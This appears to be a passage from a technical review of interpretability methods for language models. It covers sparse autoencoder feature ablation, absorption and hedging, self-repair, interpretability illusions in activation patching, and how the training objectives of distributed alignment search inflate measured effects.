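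Shafran and Geva recommend almost the opposite correction. They restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, which improved the median steering score by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. The probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Both studies rank directions by nearly the same matrix,

$$J^\top \left(\text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top\right) J$$

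averaged over prompts, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of token probabilities. One study improves steering by removing the most sensitive directions, and the other by keeping only sensitive ones.

The difference may come from the starting vectors. Probes have less capacity than difference-in-means vectors, so sensitive directions can improve them more. It may also be that the most sensitive directions are harmful and the next hundred or so are useful. Neither study applied both corrections to the same vector, which would be a simple way to test these explanations.

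## What a single feature leaves out

If someone sets a France feature to zero and the model still completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the feature might have nothing to do with France. Or it might carry only part of the information about France, with enough left elsewhere for the model to give the same answer.

An SAE writes an activation as a sum of features plus an error, so anything that a later layer reads from the activation is also a sum. If the layer reads a concept by taking the dot product with a vector $\mathbf{r}$, the reading is

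$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{r}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Ablating one feature removes only that feature's contribution. Suppose the reading for France is 10, with 5 from the main France feature, 3 from other features and 2 from the error. Ablating the main feature leaves a reading of 5. Later layers may then raise it again, for instance by attending to the word "France" earlier in the sentence.

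### Concepts that several features share

The low completeness scores that Mueller and colleagues measured suggest that SAEs often spread a concept over many features. The simplest case is feature splitting, where a small SAE may have one feature for mathematics and a larger SAE has separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a split in Gemma 2 2B between a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants to remove "starts with L" has to find both features and switch them off.

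Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it by asking the model for the first letter of a word. One SAE feature in layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with a probe for S is 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

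Ablating the "short" feature had a much larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other feature. Ablating only the part of it at right angles to the probe had no such effect, so the model was getting the letter from this feature. Ablating the S feature does nothing for this word because that feature is already at zero. The letter can be removed by ablating the "short" feature, but this also removes whatever else the feature represents about the word.

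Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Every "short" token starts with S, so the concepts "short" and "starts with S" always occur together on that token. If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, two separate features add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation but adds only $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Jin and colleagues proved that Top-K SAEs also favor the merged feature, which takes up one of the $K$ places instead of two.

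Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main features for a word's first letter are completely off and one other feature clearly has the largest effect. These rates come from a first-letter spelling task, and newer work such as *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn features in a hierarchy, uses the same task. The rates could be quite different for concepts such as countries or sentiment.

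In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a different problem that arises when an SAE has too few features. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts, A and B. A was present in 25% of inputs, and B was present in a fifth of those and never without A. The feature pointed mainly along A but had a component along B about a quarter as large. This component lowers the average squared reconstruction error from 0.05 to about 0.04, ignoring the bias and the sparsity penalty, because a feature that points only along A misses B completely whenever B is present. When two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

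Hedging causes side effects as well as incomplete removal. Ablating the feature removes some of B along with A, and there is no feature we could ablate to remove only B.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, continuing the training, and measuring how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones. If an old feature had been covering part of a concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. Hedging fell steeply as the SAEs got wider, but it hadn't disappeared at 65,536 features. In a separate test, they added a single feature, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most was for "rel", an attribute that those links use.

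### What it costs to reduce these problems

Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smallest set of features would reconstruct "short" badly if the S feature failed to fire on it. But that small set acts like a narrow SAE, so it hedges more. Jin and colleagues add that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately.

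Hedging adds some of the specific concept to a general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller sets less weight in the loss. In a toy model with four concepts, the right weight gave a nearly perfect SAE. In Gemma, weighting each set about 0.75 times as heavily as the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. However, scores on two of the benchmarks that should measure the same thing peaked at different weights, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They also don't expect a single set of weights to suit every feature.

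Jin and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that it is computed over a whole batch of tokens. The usual penalty is computed separately for each token, so it is the same whether the SAE uses one feature for a concept across tokens or a different feature on each. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 on each of two tokens. If one feature covers both, its values form the vector (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. If a separate feature covers each token, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their lengths add up to 2. Penalizing the total length therefore favours using one feature for both tokens. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the method applies this penalty only to features with similar directions.

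The new penalty reduced both problems without making the reconstructions worse, but it didn't raise the RAVEL score. The penalty's mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs the researchers checked.

### What the reconstruction error holds

If part of a concept lies outside the SAE's reconstruction, changing even perfect features would leave that part in place. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE misses, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. It would have explained none if the error were random noise.

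The predictable, or linear, part seems to include concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as SAEs get wider. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the researchers moved to wider SAEs with the same sparsity, so widening the SAE further may never capture it. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and the features it learned were about five percentage points less interpretable.

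When Engels and colleagues added either part of the SAE's error back to its reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Some of a concept could therefore plausibly remain in the error after an ablation. The reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the original activations. If this shortfall applies evenly to all features, subtracting a feature's measured contribution would leave behind about a tenth of the feature's actual contribution.

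*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses SAE features to study how models settle on a language, reports how much of each activation the SAE captures as

$$1 - \frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

and treats this number as a bound on what feature analysis can establish. It is a demanding measure. An error with only 10% of the activation's squared length is still 32% as long as the activation, so the score is 0.68. But it is an average over everything in the activation, and a particular concept could lie entirely within the features or largely in the error. Applying a probe for that concept to the error vector would be more informative.

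Studies also differ in how they handle the error when they ablate a feature. The table applies three procedures to the France example, where the main feature contributes 5 to the reading, other features contribute 3, and the error contributes 2.

| Procedure | Reading before | Reading after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the error in both runs | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Drop the error only in the edited run | 10 | 3 | 7 |
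| Drop the error in both runs | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Keeping the error shows what happens when the feature is missing from an otherwise normal model. Chanin and colleagues kept it in the first-letter experiments, and Mueller and colleagues kept it when steering. Hoang and colleagues dropped the error from both runs, which also isolates the feature, but in a model that the reconstruction has already changed. The later layers of a real model aren't linear, so the two procedures may not agree as they do in the table.

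If the error is dropped only from the edited run, changes the feature didn't cause are attributed to it. This could have affected Deng and colleagues' experiment, in which "Beijing" disappeared from the top answers after they switched off China features, because they discarded the error at every layer they edited. The model still named capitals, so discarding the errors evidently didn't ruin its answers, but it may have removed some of the information about China. Running the model with the errors discarded and all the features left on would show how much was lost.

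### Information that returns in later layers

Removing a concept from every feature and from the error at one layer may still not remove it from the model. The classic evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that fills in missing words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes can read from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, then projected the activations to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated this on what was left until no linear classifier did much better than always guessing the most common answer.

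The table shows how well BERT's final layer predicted a word after this procedure. BERT could see the word in this test, so it started at about 94%. As a control, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
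| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's predictions clearly depend on part of speech but not on where a phrase starts, although a probe can detect both. Testing this meant removing each kind of information from the model, which is a far larger change than switching off a single feature. Removing part of speech deleted about a third of BERT's 768 dimensions.

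Elazar and colleagues then removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the new probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when they removed it from the upper layers. So the model largely recovered the information when enough layers remained.

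The result was very different when the researchers hid the word from BERT. After they removed part of speech from the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. They did not settle on a reason. One possibility is that when the word is visible, later layers can recover its part of speech from the word itself, which mostly determines it.

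Another possibility is that the procedure never removed all the information. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, and Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, think BERT probably also encodes these properties nonlinearly. They note that the recovery also occurs with a removal method that covers some nonlinear encodings. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, criticize the original method for also making random changes to the activations, and recommend more precise methods. The random changes could exaggerate the drops in word accuracy, but they probably don't explain the recovery, since random damage should make information harder to recover.

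An edit can also miss information that has moved to another token. In the first-letter experiments, ablating features at the word's position had little effect after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention had copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. When they removed the attention heads that supply the recipient's name, "backup" heads did more to supply it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Some MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of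 the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

This model's developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That rules out one suggested cause, that dropout taught the model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components.

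Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads, ordinary training text and several families of models. They compare the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

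If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalization step, which divides the activation by its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and nothing but normalization follows the head, then

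$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Shrinking the activation by 2% makes up for more than a third of the loss, although no other part of the model has taken over the head's function. Setting a head's output to zero tends to shrink the activation more than replacing it with an output from other text, so the choice of ablation affects how important the head appears.

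These experiments removed heads and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same effect. More recent work makes it more plausible that they do. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even when nobody has intervened. The contributions of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if the two are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Enlarging the earlier contribution also strengthens the correction.

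If later layers respond to an edited feature in the same way, they would cancel part of what steering adds. They would also stop subtracting from a feature when someone ablates it, so the net loss would be smaller than expected. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this helps explain why steering needs such extreme strengths. But later layers leave some directions uncorrected and strengthen a few, so they could weaken or strengthen a given feature. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, so it can't be the only source of self-repair. An ablation may also activate pathways that ordinary text doesn't.

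### What it means to remove a capability

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that ablating one French-specific SAE feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French. Its comprehension of French and its general reasoning on the MMLU benchmark remained intact. The paper concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its underlying knowledge, and that the model uses separate mechanisms to produce and understand French.

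The first conclusion fits the evidence well. The feature behaves like the output features that Arad and colleagues describe, which promote certain tokens regardless of the input. Such an ablation is useful if the aim is only to change the output, as in *Qwen-Scope*'s repair of the model that mixed Chinese into an English answer. The intact MMLU score is also encouraging, since holding a refusal feature at a high value sharply lowered Phi-3's score.

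The evidence for two separate mechanisms is weaker. The model might use the same French feature for understanding and writing, but have more backup for understanding in other features, the reconstruction error or later layers. Writing French may also be easier to disrupt, because the model has to give French words higher probability than English ones at every token, while it can often understand a sentence from partial information. An edit that removed understanding but left writing intact would be much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms.

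Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge of a language, from performance, its use, and Davies and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. A claim that an edit "removed French" could mean that the model no longer writes French or that it no longer knows French. The first claim requires tests on many kinds of prompts that would normally lead to French, and the second also requires tests of reading, translating in both directions and answering French questions in English. Even if the model failed all of these tests, it might still contain the information in a form it can't use after the edit.

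Researchers can locate the remaining information by applying a probe for the concept right after the edit and again at later layers. If the probe detects the concept right after the edit, other features or the reconstruction error contain it, and ablating those features may help. A linear probe's score is a sum, so its terms show how much each feature and the error contribute. If the concept disappears and then returns at a later layer, the model has recomputed it, copied it from another token, or kept it in a form the first probe couldn't detect, and the edit has to cover more layers or more tokens.

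## Interventions that create the effect they report

Ablating a feature can fail to change the output even though the model uses the feature, for instance because of self-repair. Conversely, patching a direction can change the answer just as the label predicts even though that direction normally plays no part in producing the answer, because the patch activates a pathway to the output that is inactive when nobody intervenes.

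### A patch along an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. It can occur with only two coordinates. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) on a sentence about France and (−1, 0) on a sentence about Japan, and the output is the second coordinate, so it is 0 for both sentences. The first coordinate distinguishes the countries, but the later layers ignore it, so the researchers call such a direction "disconnected". The second coordinate could change the output but never varies, so they call it "dormant".

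Now someone patches the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the France sentence into the Japan sentence. The dot products of the two activations with $\mathbf{v}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the interchange formula gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = (-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1. The reverse patch turns (1, 0) into (0, −1) and lowers the output to −1. Judging by these two results, $\mathbf{v}$ looks like a country feature that the model uses. The table compares it with other patches from France into Japan.

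| What the patch swaps | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The value along $\mathbf{v}$ differs between the sentences only because of the first coordinate. But the edit runs along all of $\mathbf{v}$, so it also moves the second coordinate, which no sentence does. If two activations differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, and $\mathbf{v}$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with it, the patch moves the dormant coordinate by

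$$\delta \cos\varphi \sin\varphi$$

The change in the output is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals $\delta/2$, so a search that rewards bigger changes will tend to mix the two directions equally.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds its output to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. The neurons' activations can therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the layer's output.

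Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They patched each direction between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch makes the model choose the giver's name instead of the recipient's.

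Normally, the logit of the correct name is about 3.5 higher than that of the wrong one. The table shows how much of this lead each patch removed on average, and how often the model's answer switched to the wrong name. A removal of more than 100% means the wrong name came out ahead.

| What the patch swaps | Lead removed, MLP | Answers switched, MLP | Lead removed, residual stream | Answers switched, residual stream |
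|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

For the MLP, the part that is read is the part that affects the layer's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three main name-choosing heads can use.

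The MLP direction behaves like $\mathbf{v}$ in the example. Removing the part of it that can't affect the output by itself eliminates most of its effect, and swapping all the neurons at once slightly strengthens the correct answer. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A successful patch in this layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned anything about name order.

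Makelov and colleagues give the residual-stream direction as an example of a genuine feature. They calculated which direction most strongly shifts the attention of the name-choosing heads from one name to the other. The DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to supply the name order also write to the DAS direction. Earlier components can affect later layers at this token position only through the residual stream. They therefore recommend using DAS there rather than inside MLPs, and checking a direction against the model's known mechanism as well as its output.

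### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these effects as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons, and object to both the test for an illusion and the evidence.

Wu and colleagues object to the test using a small network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third hidden value seems to carry $x$, while $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is the supposed illusion. Patching either one from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output, then checks whether the patch still has its effect. When Wu and colleagues applied the test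 to the third hidden value, the patch raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the test rejected a direction it should accept.

The 20% figure depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Patching the subspace that this part spans means rescaling it to length one, which restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the supposed illusion. Without rescaling, the supposed illusion keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine carrier. The test therefore fails in this network with or without rescaling.

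The reply also argues more generally that a genuine representation will usually have a part that later layers ignore, because the activations that real inputs produce can have components in the ignored directions. A network can also contain the same information more than once. If a model computes $x - x + x$, there is no unique answer to which copy of $x$ it uses. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the two directions. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and these have different functions.

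Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. When they repeated the experiment, they switched about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they read the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the other measure, the share of the model's lead that the intervention removes. A model that prefers the correct name by 50.5% to 49.5% loses half its lead if the probability drops to 50.25%, although its behaviour hardly changes. This warning is fair, but the normal lead in this task is much bigger, at odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. That is a large change even if it rarely switches the answer, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would switch it.

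The second experiment in the original paper is weaker. It found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that changed which facts the model stated, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to reproduce the other prompt's answer, and probably works for no other fact. The objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

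Both sides accept that patching the MLP direction has some effect and that swapping all the neurons doesn't have the same effect, but they disagree about what this means. Perhaps the MLP really has two subspaces for name order whose effects normally cancel, like the diagonal directions in the first table, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any one layer. But their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two components communicating through the residual stream has such a pair, and they find it implausible that all these pairs are meaningful. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

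The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on whether the layer learned to represent name order. It doesn't settle whether "illusion" is the right word for an effect that an intervention can reliably produce but the model doesn't produce by itself. The choice of word matters little to someone who only wants to control the model.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

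Research on fact editing had already found that an edit can work somewhere other than where the model seems to store the information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", to lower the probability of the correct answer. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of that probability returns.

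The researchers also edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to whether an edit there would succeed, although one would expect edits to work best in the layer where a fact is stored. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

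These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

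Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. ROME changes the MLP's output weights from $W$ to $W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^\top$. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, this changes the layer's output by the amount on the left, while patching a direction $\mathbf{v}$ changes it by the amount on the right:

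$$(\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a} \qquad\qquad (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,W\mathbf{v}$$

Both interventions read one number from the activation and use it to write one vector. The number can come from a direction that the layer's output normally ignores, so the edit can work even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

To test this, the researchers approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. The approximation was close from layer 20 to layer 35, but the intervention lost almost all of its effect when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The researchers don't call the edit itself an illusion, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

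### Activations that ordinary text doesn't produce

The patched activation (0, 1) in the first example has a nonzero second coordinate, which neither sentence produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions commonly produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Some swap will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

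Three methods were also tested in language models: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from one another. If leaving the natural region were enough to invalidate an intervention, very few interventions would be valid.

Such a departure is harmless if it lies entirely in directions that don't affect the later layers. It can also be harmless if the later layers depend only on part of the information in a value, say, whether it is positive. Changing the value from 3 to 1 then makes no difference, even if 1 never normally occurs together with the rest of the activation. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, because one that doesn't affect the output could still mislead someone studying a layer in between.

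The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, three neurons read a four-entry activation, and the network assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is positive:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5) \\ n_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) \\ n_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4) \end{aligned}$$

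Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
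| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works in both cases, but in the first it works only because of the third neuron, which never fires on a natural input. Moving that edited activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, switches the third neuron off and returns the sum to 0.

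A hidden pathway can also cause side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context-dependent number to the example. After the first edit, the network still answers A when this number is below 0.75 but answers C when it is above. No natural activation leads to C while the number is below 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would consider the edit safe.

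As a partial remedy, the researchers added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a small synthetic task, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes they hadn't been trained on. The researchers caution that smaller departures from natural activations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

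### When a part does more than the whole

Most interventions move activations at least somewhat outside their natural region, so it would help to know how much of an effect the model produces by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with a reference patch, which replaces the whole activation at the same place with the one from another input. The patch requires no training and carries over everything the model computed there for that input.

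Intervening on a learned direction often has a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation that includes it. In the name experiment, even the validated direction removed 140.7% of the lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the two activations and $\mathbf{w}$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one changes the output by $(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d} \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta})$. For a full set of directions at right angles to one another, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

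$$\sum_i (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts counteract it. In the first table of this section, the diagonal directions have effects of 1 and −1, which cancel, so the whole has an effect of 0.

A larger effect isn't a sign of a cleaner feature, even when the total effect is nonzero. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1, 1)$. Intervening on the whole space has an effect of 1, and so does intervening only along (1, 0), the direction in which the two inputs differ. The direction halfway between $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction gets its extra effect by changing the second coordinate, which is the same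 for both inputs.

This halfway direction always has the largest effect for a given pair of inputs. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and is less than 90 degrees, then

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the corresponding average angle at the model's last activation before the output, for tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3, so a single direction can have more than three times the effect of the activation that contains it.

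### How the training objective inflates the effect

Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its training objective. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual loss, which rewards a higher probability for the other input's answer. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) trains DAS to switch as many answers as possible. Neither objective penalizes an edit that pushes the output further than the other input would.

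Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks each. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with the usual loss exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the researchers kept the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to the squared difference from the full effect, the result was typically within 3% of the full effect.

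Earlier in the network, an activation at one token usually carries only part of the relevant information, so the effect of swapping it has to be measured. In the six smallest models, DAS with the usual loss had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. It also changed the output at 4,300 places where swapping the whole activation, either alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no detectable positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

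In one of the larger cases, the film review read "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping in the whole activation from a negative review moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review did. Swapping only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the model's attention as it was before the edit, the effect of the DAS direction fell to about 9%. The direction had apparently made later tokens attend more to "cherished", which the whole activation from the negative review didn't do. Across all the places they tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the DAS direction's extra effect over the whole-activation swap, but left 90% of the effect of the whole-activation swap itself.

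The training objective also affects the size of the effect at these places. DAS trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input still exceeded the effect of the whole activation, by about as much as DAS with the usual loss. Training it to match the effect of the whole activation at that place removed most of the excess. An untrained difference in means also stayed close to the effect of the whole activation. But the direction halfway between the difference in means and the average gradient, also untrained, had about twice the summed effect. Training therefore inflates the effect by finding directions like this one.

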